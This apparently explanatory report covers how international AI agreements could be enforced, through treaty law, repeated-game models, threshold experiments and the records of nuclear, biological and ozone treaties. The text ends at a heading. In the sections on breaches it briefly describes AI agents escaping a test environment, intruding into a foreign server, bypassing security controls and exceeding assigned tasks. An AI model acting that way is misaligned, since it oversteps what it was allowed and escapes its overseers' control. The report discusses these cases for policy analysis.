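# Enforcing International AI Agreements When AI Systems Cannot Be Punished

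## What treaties bind and what penalties are for

In international AI agreements, states commit to limiting or supervising the development and use of artificial intelligence. States usually keep their agreements because they would lose trade, cooperation, or the other side's restraint if they broke them. An AI system loses none of these things, and it may act in ways that no government or company chose. It is therefore an open question how far threatening a government can influence an AI system's behavior, and the answer depends on the people or organizations between the government and the system.

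As of early December 2026, no binding agreement among the leading AI states limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The closest thing to one is an understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from their November talks.

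### From state to company to system

A treaty affects AI systems indirectly. It binds the states that join it, those states regulate companies, and the companies build and run the systems. When an army or intelligence service runs a system itself, the state controls it without going through a company.

Each step can fail separately. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that sets the general rules for treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A government that does join must turn its promise into rules that companies follow, and the companies must then make their systems comply. This last step is uncertain because AI systems can do things their developers did not intend. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six American companies agreed, under a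 voluntary accord with the White House, to announce internal controls by the end of 2026 to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

A penalty, meaning a loss that others impose after a breach, works on a party that can foresee it, dislikes it and controls the conduct being penalised. Governments generally foresee and dislike sanctions, but they control a company's laboratory only indirectly. Companies foresee and dislike fines, but they do not fully control their own AI systems. The AI system is most directly involved in the conduct, but a trade embargo takes nothing away from it. Whether another threat would change its behaviour depends on how its developer trained it, and only experiments can settle that.

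Arms control has always governed objects that cannot be punished. Negotiators instead threatened the government that owned the warhead, which was enough because a warhead stays where it is until somebody moves or fires it. Weapons do suffer accidents, but a missile with a faulty switch does not try other ways to launch. An AI agent, a system that takes an instruction in ordinary language and then acts over many steps without further guidance, may do something similar. The International Committee of the Red Cross draws a related contrast in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), where it calls autonomous weapons "unpredictable", unlike a bullet with a known trajectory.

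Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, takes the point much further in Persuasion. He argues that all of international security is built on the assumption that humans control the most dangerous weapons, and that superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people) would pursue its own objectives. Miotti is campaigning for a ban, and his case rests on a forecast about systems that companies are still trying to build. The difficulty for treaties arises even without superintelligence, as soon as an agent can do something forbidden that nobody told it to do.

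This possibility means there are two types of breach. A breach is any conduct that an agreement forbids, whoever or whatever carried it out. In a *deliberate breach*, a government or company decided on the conduct. For instance, a state might sign a cap on the size of AI models and then order a national laboratory to train a larger one in an undeclared data centre. An *unintended breach* results from an AI system's own conduct, without a decision by the state or company responsible for it. Suppose a treaty forbids AI intrusions into foreign networks, and a company is testing an agent's hacking skills on practice targets. The agent escapes the test environment and breaks into a server abroad, though no one at the company or in its government wanted it to.

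The second example is plausible. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* describes recent incidents in which agents bypassed security controls, reached real-world systems and went beyond their assigned tasks. A legal proposal, *Treaty-Following AI*, lists among the obstacles to any AI treaty the risk that agents would exploit its loopholes "whether by state order or not". The other parties to a treaty could not tell which had happened by looking at the foreign server, because it looks the same either way. A government can therefore blame the agent for an intrusion it ordered, or may fail to persuade anyone that it gave no order.

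### What a penalty changes

The standard explanation for why states would need penalties is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the version that advocates of an AI race implicitly accept. If neither of two states races to build the most powerful AI, each gets 3 units of benefit. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whether the other state holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0).

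Now suppose each state that races incurs a penalty *p*. If the other state keeps the agreement, racing yields 4 − *p* and restraint yields 3, so restraint is the better choice when *p* exceeds 1. If the other state is already racing, racing yields 2 − *p* and restraint yields 0, so *p* must exceed 2. The penalty must be larger when detection is uncertain. If the other state discovers a breach with probability *q*, the expected penalty is *qp*, so with a one-in-four chance of discovery, *p* must exceed 4 even when the other state keeps the agreement. Only the order of the payoffs is meaningful in the original table, so these thresholds illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of actual penalties. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reject the table as a description of the real situation, because they think racing brings catastrophic risks to the racer too. If they are right, a smaller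 penalty would be enough, or no penalty would be needed.

In this game a penalty changes the payoff of a choice. Nobody chooses an unintended breach, so the penalty has to influence the earlier decision about how much care to take. Suppose that better containment costs a company *c* and lowers the chance of a breach from *a* to *b*. The threat of a penalty makes the containment worth buying when (*a* − *b*) × *qp* is larger than *c*. A large enough *p* can justify a good deal of caution, provided that caution works. If the available safeguards barely lower the chance of a breach, *a* − *b* is close to zero and even a severe penalty adds almost no safety. The only reliable way to avoid the penalty is then not to build or run the system, and a government that wants the system for other reasons may prefer to accept the risk.

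Many penalties have a *shared cost*, meaning that they also hurt those who impose them. A state that imposes an embargo loses its own exports, and if one party's breach ends the whole agreement, every party loses what the agreement gave them. A shared cost can make a threat less believable, because the states that would carry it out have reason to hesitate. It can also make a state more afraid to breach the agreement, if that state values the agreement as much as the others do.

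### Punishment, denial and time

*Deterrence by punishment* works by threatening a penalty after an act, while *deterrence by denial* discourages the act by making it unlikely to succeed. A burglar may stay away from a house because of the prison sentence or because of the lock, but the lock also stops an intruder who has never heard of prison. Similarly, a barrier can block an AI system's conduct whether or not the system weighs consequences, as long as the system cannot get round it. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out their instructions except where doing so would violate a named treaty. This would put the barrier inside the agent, and the paper describes it as a constraint that operates before the agent acts.

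Which barriers are practical depends on how developers make AI systems. They produce a model by *training*, in which a computer adjusts billions of numerical parameters, using vast amounts of text and other data, until the model's outputs score well. Developers do not write the model's behaviour line by line, and they understand only part of how it arises. *Running* a model means using the finished parameters to produce answers or actions. Both take computing work, or *compute*, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 2,000 advanced chips would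 take about three months to train it. Running the same model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, which a handful of chips can supply. A cap on training thus targets a large, slow activity, but it does not restrict what existing models do.

Another option is *supply-side control*, which means limiting access to the inputs of AI development, above all advanced chips and the machines that make them. Miotti points out in Persuasion that this involves few firms. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only builder of the lithography machines that TSMC needs, and Nvidia in the United States produces most of the leading designs. Governments already use this leverage outside any treaty. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres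 where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Miotti expects the leverage to weaken, because better algorithms and more efficient hardware could reduce the resources a dangerous system requires until nobody can monitor them.

*Verification* covers measures that let one party check whether another is following the rules, such as inspections, declarations and satellite images of data centres. It makes punishment possible by revealing whom to punish. It also helps with denial, because other parties can interrupt a project once they have found it. But inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance may also see military or commercial secrets, a problem that *Treaty-Following AI* counts among the main political hurdles to AI agreements.

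The value of these measures depends on two intervals. *Detection lag* is the time between a breach and its discovery by the other parties. *Breakout time* is the time a state would need, after abandoning an agreement, to obtain what the agreement forbids. If a state would need nine months to train a prohibited model and the others would notice after four, they would have five months to persuade, penalise or obstruct it. Verification widens this window by shortening detection lag, and supply-side control widens it by lengthening breakout time, since a state without enough chips has to find them first. Breakout time does not really apply to an unintended breach, because no state is trying to obtain anything. Detection lag still matters, but the responsible government may be as unaware of the breach as everyone else. In the case of the escaped agent, the government may find out after the victim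 does.

### How international law answers a breach

No world police enforces treaties. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that drafts codifications of international law, describes a decentralised system in which injured states seek to enforce their own rights. They can do this in several ways, which have different preconditions.

The mildest is *retorsion*, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation of the state that commits it, such as an embargo, a cut in voluntary aid or a limit on diplomatic contacts. Because retorsion is lawful, it requires no prior breach, which makes it the natural tool against a country that never joined the treaty and so cannot breach it. Miotti proposes that members of a ban on superintelligence should answer an outsider's project with export controls and sanctions. These measures would largely be retorsion, provided no trade agreement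 with the outsider forbids them.

*Countermeasures* are otherwise unlawful acts that a state takes in response to another state's unlawful act, such as freezing that state's assets despite an agreement that protects them. Article 22 of the final articles of August 2001, in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), recognises them. Under the International Law Commission's conditions, countermeasures may target only the responsible state, must be proportionate, may not involve force, and must have effects that are reversible as far as possible. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. If it misjudged the facts and no breach occurred, it has itself broken the law. The Commission cites a dispute between the United States and France over an air services agreement, in which the American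 measures were lawful because France had in fact committed a breach. A state that suspects a hidden AI project therefore needs good evidence before it can safely take countermeasures, which is another reason to want verification.

Countermeasures are awkward to use as a deterrent because they are meant to make a state stop its breach and repair the damage, and they must end once it has done so. The Commission calls them "a form of inducement, not punishment". If a state trains a forbidden model, halts when others find out and offers compensation, it still has the model. Unless the treaty defines keeping the model as a continuing breach, or requires the state to delete it, the legal ground for further pressure becomes doubtful. Negotiators can address this in advance, because special rules in a treaty override the Commission's rules.

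Countermeasures also require a wrongful act *by a state*. This condition is easy to meet when a government breaches an agreement deliberately. When the breach is unintended, meeting it depends on attribution (the legal rules for when conduct counts as a state's own) or on whether the state broke a separate duty to prevent the harm.

A party may instead seek to suspend or terminate the treaty. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows this after a material breach, which it defines as an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured party may invoke the breach to suspend or end the agreement. In a larger treaty, the other parties can do this by unanimous agreement, either towards the defaulting state alone or among all of them. A specially affected party may suspend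 the treaty between itself and the defaulter. If one party's breach radically changes the position of every other party, each of them may suspend its own performance. This last rule would suit a pact against racing, in which one state's secret project undermines everyone's reason for restraint. It is also the clearest case of a response that harms those who use it, since the states that suspend the pact lose its protection just as the offender does.

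Procedure also takes time. Article 65 requires a party to notify the others of the measure it proposes and, except in cases of special urgency, to wait at least three months for objections. In the earlier example, this wait would use up three of the five months that remained after discovery. If breakout time were short, an AI treaty would need a faster clause, or its parties would have to argue urgency every time.

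The United Nations Security Council can take the strongest measures. Under the UN Charter, it may impose economic and diplomatic sanctions (Article 41) or authorise force (Article 42), and all members must carry out its decisions. It can act on a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, even if no treaty has been violated and the law does not attribute the conduct to a state. In principle, the Council could therefore respond to an AI system that nobody had ordered to do anything. But such decisions need nine of the fifteen votes, including the concurring votes of the five permanent members. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are permanent members, so either could veto measures against itself.

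## Formal models of agreements held together by shared costs

Both leading AI powers hold a veto in the Security Council, so an agreement between them would have to depend on what each would lose if it collapsed. Economists call such an agreement *self-enforcing*. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett attributes the need for self-enforcement to sovereignty. Two people in a one-time prisoner's dilemma could sign a contract that a court would enforce. States have no such court, but they interact repeatedly, and the models below show how much that can achieve.

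### The repeated game

Suppose two states choose in each round whether to comply with their agreement or breach it. If both comply, each gets 3. If only one breaches, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both breach, each gets 1. A single round is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. When the rounds repeat, each state can comply until it discovers that the other has breached, and then never comply again. Game theorists call this the *grim strategy*.

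Whether the rule deters a breach depends on how much a state cares about the future. The discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of one unit of benefit that arrives one period later. A payoff of 3 in every period is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total, or 30 when *d* is 0.9. A government has a low *d* if it looks no further than the next election or doubts that the agreement will last.

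Now let the detection lag be *L* periods. A breacher collects 5 in each of those periods and 1 in every period afterwards, which is worth (5 − 4*d*ᴸ)/(1 − *d*). Compliance is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*ᴸ, which simplifies to *d*ᴸ ≥ 0.5. With a lag of one period, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough, so a state that values the next period half as much as this one will comply. With a lag of four periods, *d* must be at least 0.84, because the punishment comes later and an impatient government gives it less weight.

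*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) uses a game of this kind to examine how demanding a treaty can be. In the game, two countries would each set tariffs at 100 per cent without an agreement. Deeper cuts bring larger joint benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Treaties with cuts deeper than about 37 per cent fail in this model even under the threat of permanent retaliation, because the cheated country has nothing further to withdraw.

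In the same analysis, a punishment deters if the offender's loss is at least as large as its gain, regardless of the harm to the victim. The law of countermeasures, however, requires a response proportionate to the injury. A secret training project might greatly benefit the state that runs it without causing anyone a legally measurable injury, and a proportionate response would then be too small to deter.

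### A prize that survives discovery

In the game so far, a breacher's advantage ends when the other side finds out. That is roughly how tariffs work, but a state that has trained a forbidden AI model still has the model afterwards. Let *W* be the present value of this lasting prize, and *q* the probability that the breacher secures it before detection. Compliance now requires

*qW* ≤ (4*d*ᴸ − 2)/(1 − *d*).

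The right-hand side is what the breacher loses when cooperation ends, minus what it gains while the breach is secret. With *d* = 0.9 and a lag of four periods, the loss is 13.1 and the gain is 6.9, so the breach is worthwhile if the expected prize exceeds 6.2.

| Detection lag (*L*) | Lowest *d* that supports compliance without a prize | Largest expected prize (*qW*) that compliance survives, at *d* = 0.9 |
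|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.50 | 16 |
| 2 periods | 0.71 | 12.4 |
| 4 periods | 0.84 | 6.2 |
| 7 periods | 0.91 | None: compliance fails even without a prize |

A longer lag also gives the secret project more time to succeed, which raises *q*. Suppose the project has a one-in-ten chance of success in each period. If the lag is one period, *q* is 0.1 and the state will comply unless the prize is worth more than 160. If the lag is four periods, *q* is 0.34 and the state will break the agreement for a prize of just over 18. For comparison, permanent mutual compliance is worth 30.

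Advocates of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every cognitive task, believe that the prize is enormous. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct their view, sole control of AGI would bring a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for complete world domination. On that assumption, *qW* exceeds any figure in the table unless *q* is tiny. The inequality also overstates the agreement's strength, because it assumes that the winner still suffers retaliation, which a dominant state could prevent. If a breacher has an even chance of escaping retaliation this way, its expected loss in the four-period example falls from 13.1 to 6.6. That is less than the 6.9 it gains while undetected, so it would benefit from the breach even without the prize.

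Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring so much. Perhaps no single step in capability is decisive, and the leader would need to be many steps ahead. Such a lead may be hard to build if extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, since followers would then need fewer resources to catch up than the leader needs to advance. AI companies' security is also not good enough to stop a determined state from stealing the leading model, and rivals could sabotage the project. Each of these points lowers *q* or *W*. But a government acts on its own estimate of the prize, so these doubts support a treaty only if the government shares them.

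The payoff tables in the same work describe a single choice between two states, with no sanctions or detection lag, but their payoffs can also be used in the repeated game. Under the grim strategy and the payoffs that advocates of racing implicitly accept, compliance again requires *d*ᴸ ≥ 0.5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, to reflect the catastrophic risks of a race. This reduces the threshold to one third and, with *d* = 0.9, raises the longest tolerable lag from six periods to ten. These figures show at most the direction of the effect, which is that an agreement is more stable when its members expect a worse outcome if it collapses.

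### Threats that hurt the state that makes them

The same fear can discourage a state from carrying out its threat. If the innocent party responds to a breach by abandoning the agreement, both its payoff and the offender's drop from 3 to 1. With *d* = 0.9, each side would gain 20 by forgiving the breach and starting again. Both will therefore be tempted to renegotiate, and a state that expects forgiveness has little reason to comply.

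Game theorists call an agreement *renegotiation-proof* if its punishments survive this temptation. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) presents two models of environmental treaties, one of which includes this requirement. In the other, the number of members, the terms of the treaty and the behaviour of outsiders all depend on one another. In both models, a self-enforcing agreement can do little better than no agreement when many countries share a resource. One difficulty is that a single country's breach harms each of the others only a little, while general retaliation would harm them a lot and would also hurt countries that had kept the rules. An AI agreement between two dominant powers would avoid much of this problem, at least until more states could build frontier systems.

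Paying reluctant states can persuade them to accept their share of the burden, but Barrett finds that payments alone barely change what a treaty can enforce.

States can make a threat believable by letting the punisher profit from carrying it out. Suppose the offender must make amends by complying for a time while the other state does not. The innocent state then receives 5 a period instead of 3, so it has no reason to forgive early. With *d* = 0.9, one period of amends is enough to deter a breach if the lag is one period, and five periods are enough if the lag is four. The offender would accept these terms because refusing only postpones the return to cooperation. In an AI race, however, the offender would have to keep to the agreed limits while its rival trained without any. If a head start could bring a decisive advantage, five periods of amends might give the rival that advantage, so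 no government would agree to them.

Another approach directs the cost at offenders and outsiders. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, and that trade restrictions might do both. If exclusion from trade costs a state more than it gains by staying outside, it will want to join as long as enough others do. Barrett warns that restrictions strong enough to make states join may lack credibility and legitimacy. One reason for doubt is that the restrictions also impose costs on the states that use them.

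Under the grim strategy, even an accidental breach ends cooperation. Suppose that in each period there is a probability *a* that an AI system breaks the rules on its own and the other side retaliates in this way. The agreement's expected life is then shorter, so each state has less future benefit to protect. In the model, this risk has the same effect as impatience, replacing *d* with *d*(1 − *a*). If *d* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.1, the product is 0.81. Compliance previously survived a lag of four periods, but the same lag now reduces the left-hand side of the condition to 0.43, below the required 0.5. The risk of accidents therefore makes deliberate breaches more attractive.

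The parties could restore the agreement's expected life by forgiving unintended breaches, but they would then need a way to distinguish these from deliberate ones. Shorter punishments are a compromise, because they sacrifice less cooperation after an accidental breach but, as the tariff example showed, can support only a less demanding treaty.

### What a good compliance record proves

These models make punishment central, but many treaty scholars think it matters little in practice. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their agreements. They concede that nobody can prove this or its opposite statistically, but they find it plausible for three reasons. First, recalculating the costs and benefits of every commitment would be expensive, so officials usually follow the established rule. Second, states negotiate treaties to fit their interests, and their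 understanding of those interests may change during the negotiations. Third, governments feel some obligation to obey rules they have accepted, and Chayes and Chayes cite the care states take in drafting those rules as evidence.

On this view, states rarely violate agreements wilfully. Apparent breaches more often arise because the text is ambiguous, a state lacks the means to carry out its promise, or economic and social changes take time. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly and hard to organise, and doubt that they work. They and like-minded scholars favour better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness. They argue that openness can deter cheating even without sanctions, because a state that expects to be discovered also expects to gain less from cheating.

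Downs and colleagues replied that a good record of compliance may show only that states make easy promises. They compare treaties to a school orchestra whose board cuts rehearsals by three quarters, then finds that it makes no more mistakes than an orchestra in a neighbouring district. The board might conclude that rehearsals are useless, when in fact the orchestra has switched to simpler music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect members to violate. The important factor is therefore a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. If most treaties are shallow, high compliance with little enforcement does not show whether states would comply with a deep treaty without enforcement.

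Downs and colleagues acknowledge that this argument alone cannot show that enforcement works. Their objection is weak if serious prisoner's dilemmas are rare in international regulation, and nobody can observe states' payoffs directly to check. They therefore look for indirect evidence in policy areas where rules became stricter over time, and report that enforcement grew as agreements deepened in trade and European integration. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. However, governments can write penalties into a treaty, but do not know how to produce those other changes on demand.

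A halt to frontier AI development would be a deep commitment by this definition. Governments would have to give up something that some of them think could decide the balance of power, while their companies were investing heavily in it. Good compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence that states would keep such a promise without a credible penalty.

Chayes and Chayes's account fits unintended breaches much better. They contrast a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere with a duty to cut sulphur dioxide emissions. Only states test nuclear weapons, and any state can choose not to. Emissions come from power stations and cars, so a government must pass laws, write detailed regulations and enforce them against private parties. It may do so in good faith and still miss the target. An AI treaty adds a further difficulty, because a company that obeys every regulation may still fail to control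 its system. Technical assistance is the usual remedy for incapacity, but neither assistance nor punishment will achieve much if nobody knows how to solve the problem.

### When nobody knows where the danger lies

If going too far would bring disaster on everyone, fear of the disaster might hold an agreement together without retaliation or any other penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg. They had climate change in mind but did not tell the participants. They regard the results as relevant to any dangerous threshold that groups must act together to avoid.

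The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and contribute them to a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost money. Before contributing, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. Ten groups played each of four versions of the game. In the basic version, the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15. In the second, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel determined it after the players had contributed. The fourth combined both uncertainties.

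A known threshold gives each player a selfish reason to contribute if the others do. If the other nine players give 15 chips each, the tenth can complete the pool for €6 and avoid losing €15. An unknown threshold removes this reason. The cheap chips bring the group only to 100, where disaster is still certain. Each further chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.20, of which €0.15 comes from lowering the probability of disaster by one percentage point and €0.05 is the fixed return each player gets from every chip. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so everyone would benefit if everyone bought the expensive chips.

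The groups behaved much as this reasoning predicts. With a known threshold, 8 of 10 groups avoided disaster when the size of the loss was fixed, and all 10 did when it was uncertain. With an unknown threshold, disaster was certain for 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 per cent likely for the other four, and the spin of the wheel then brought disaster to all four. When only the threshold was uncertain, groups contributed 77 chips on average, compared with 151 in the basic version, even though their members had proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more. About 82 per cent of these players gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent of players in the basic version gave at least as much as they had pledged. Two groups failed in the basic version, each because one player gave far less than they had pledged.

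Cooperation recovers only when uncertainty about the threshold is very small. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, repeated the game with narrower ranges. No group avoided disaster when the threshold lay between 135 and 165, or between 140 and 160. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups in ten avoided it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tried a more realistic sequence with 240 participants in groups of six. Over ten rounds, each player could put part of a $40 endowment into a common account. Some groups started with a threshold anywhere between $0 and $240 and received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to within 10 per cent of the expected value encouraged cooperation and made disaster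 less likely, though not reliably. Narrowing it to within 30 per cent did not have this effect.

Negotiators of AI agreements face an unknown threshold. Many people fear that some level of capability would be catastrophic, but nobody can say which level, or whether a developer would notice on reaching it. The experiments suggest that governments in this position could sincerely share the fear, announce ambitious goals and still do too little. Students playing for a few euros are a rough stand-in for governments, however, and the AI problem differs from the game. A single developer could cross the threshold even if everyone else held back, which makes cooperation on AI more fragile in this respect.

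A treaty could replace the unknown line with an agreed one, such as a cap on the compute used in training. States would then know exactly what counts as a breach, which would help with verification and reduce the ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes describe. But the cap would not restore the incentive in the basic version of the game, where every player knew that falling one chip short of the threshold would bring disaster. A government that exceeded a negotiated cap by a tenth could reasonably expect nothing terrible to follow. Barrett and Dannenberg make a similar point about climate targets: a threshold is a credible threat only if it comes from science rather than from politicians. An agreed cap would still need penalties, or barriers that make exceeding it difficult.

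Better science could narrow the range of uncertainty about where the danger begins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer's most capable system stays within a *safety range*, the level of capability the developer can handle safely. Tests of AI systems help to estimate both quantities. But knowing that a system is close to the limit achieves little if the developer would lose too much by stopping, and a race increases that loss. In the threshold experiments, accurate knowledge was often enough because no player could gain by pushing the group into disaster. A government that sees a decisive advantage just short of the danger, or that does not believe in the danger, has a reason to continue that the students in those experiments did not have.

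## The record of past treaties

Past treaties offer indirect evidence on whether penalties could hold an AI agreement together. The broadest statistical review is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). It covers 224 studies that tried to measure what treaties among more than two countries achieved, and pools the results of 82 of them.

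The studies covered outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour. To compare them, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a Z-statistic, the number of standard errors between an estimate and zero. They concluded that treaties in a field had an effect if the field's pooled result differed from zero at the 95 per cent confidence level. A Z-statistic grows with the size of the study as well as the size of the effect, so it is a poor measure of how much good a treaty did.

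Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties had no measurable effect, although Poirier and Hoffman concede that some of them may lack rigorous studies. In these five fields, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, were the only design feature that seemed able to improve results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

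This supports the case for penalties, and it partly avoids the problem of shallow commitments, since the studies measured results and not just obedience to rules. But countries that already intend to comply are more likely to join a treaty, which makes it look more effective than it is. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, a reply to the political scientist Jana von Stein, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) agreed that this bias is a real problem but argued that a treaty can attract willing states and also constrain them afterwards.

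Selection can also work in the other direction. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, expecting few consequences if they ignore the treaties. Several studies found that human rights improve after ratification, but Chilton and Posner (2018) argue in *Treaties and Human Rights* that these studies may have mistaken existing long-term trends for the effects of treaties.

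Enforcement clauses also have a selection problem. Negotiators may find it easiest to include sanctions when the members already want to comply, which would make sanctions look more useful than they are. They may also insist on sanctions where they most fear cheating, which would make sanctions look less useful.

Transparency may do more than the pooled results suggest. The Paris Agreement on climate change has no formal enforcement mechanism and relies on publicity to embarrass countries that miss their targets. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* describes a study that found that this approach is an effective incentive for many countries. Embarrassment has less effect on a government willing to leave the agreement. The United States' withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*.

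In Hoffman and colleagues' data, treaties seemed to have larger effects when fewer countries negotiated them, which is somewhat encouraging for an AI agreement between a few powers. Effects were also larger at signing than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiation itself may change how governments behave, but governments might equally have changed their behavior first and signed as a result.

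### How earlier treaties handled breaches

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous atomic activity. Violators would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and refused to surrender its veto. It was already developing its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

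The Baruch Plan never came into force, so it never tested whether punishment without a veto would deter anyone. Its failure shows how hard it is to create such a penalty, because the states that might suffer it must first agree to it. Another obstacle, besides the veto, was that the plan would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb while the United States kept its own for an unspecified period.

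Inspection was the main difficulty in negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to check might also spy. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, not a technical calculation.

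Opponents of a complete ban could also point to *cavity decoupling*, muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but how much it would help a country cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a test would leave. The treaty the two sides signed later in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which required intrusive inspection. Both countries continued to test underground for more than 25 years.

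The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980 but could not force an inspection, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. The detection lag, measured from the start of the breach to its confirmation, was therefore close to two decades, and no penalty under the convention followed.

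Negotiators later tried and failed to add a verification system. Daley attributes this partly to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, and partly to the technology. On the technology, Daley draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which studies how arms control suffers when a technology has both civilian and military uses. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no peaceful purpose, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

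The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, penalizes countries that stay out by barring members from trading the controlled chemicals with them. Barrett discusses this kind of trade restriction. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the protocol and all UN members later ratified it. Developed countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, by 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010.

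Members have hardly needed to use the trade restrictions, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the treaty's other advantages. Industry developed substitutes for CFCs, and a fund paid for developing countries to switch to them. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* notes that some researchers consider the ozone problem "benign" for the European Community, meaning that its member states wanted much the same thing. Few governments have thought CFCs could decide the balance of power, so a similar trade restriction might have less influence on a state seeking decisive AI capabilities.

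The Montreal Protocol also provides a rare example of a breach that a government apparently did not order. Atmospheric measurements published in 2018 showed that emissions of CFC-11 had risen since about 2012, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The breach took about six years to discover, and the treaty's members imposed no sanctions on China. Chinese officials then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell because the government could find the factories and close them.

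The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its limit would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus a further 30 per cent. But countries still had to negotiate their limits for that period, so an offender could ask for a generous one. Countries could also leave before the penalty applied. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, just before the first period ended.

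### Nuclear safeguards and the problem of exit

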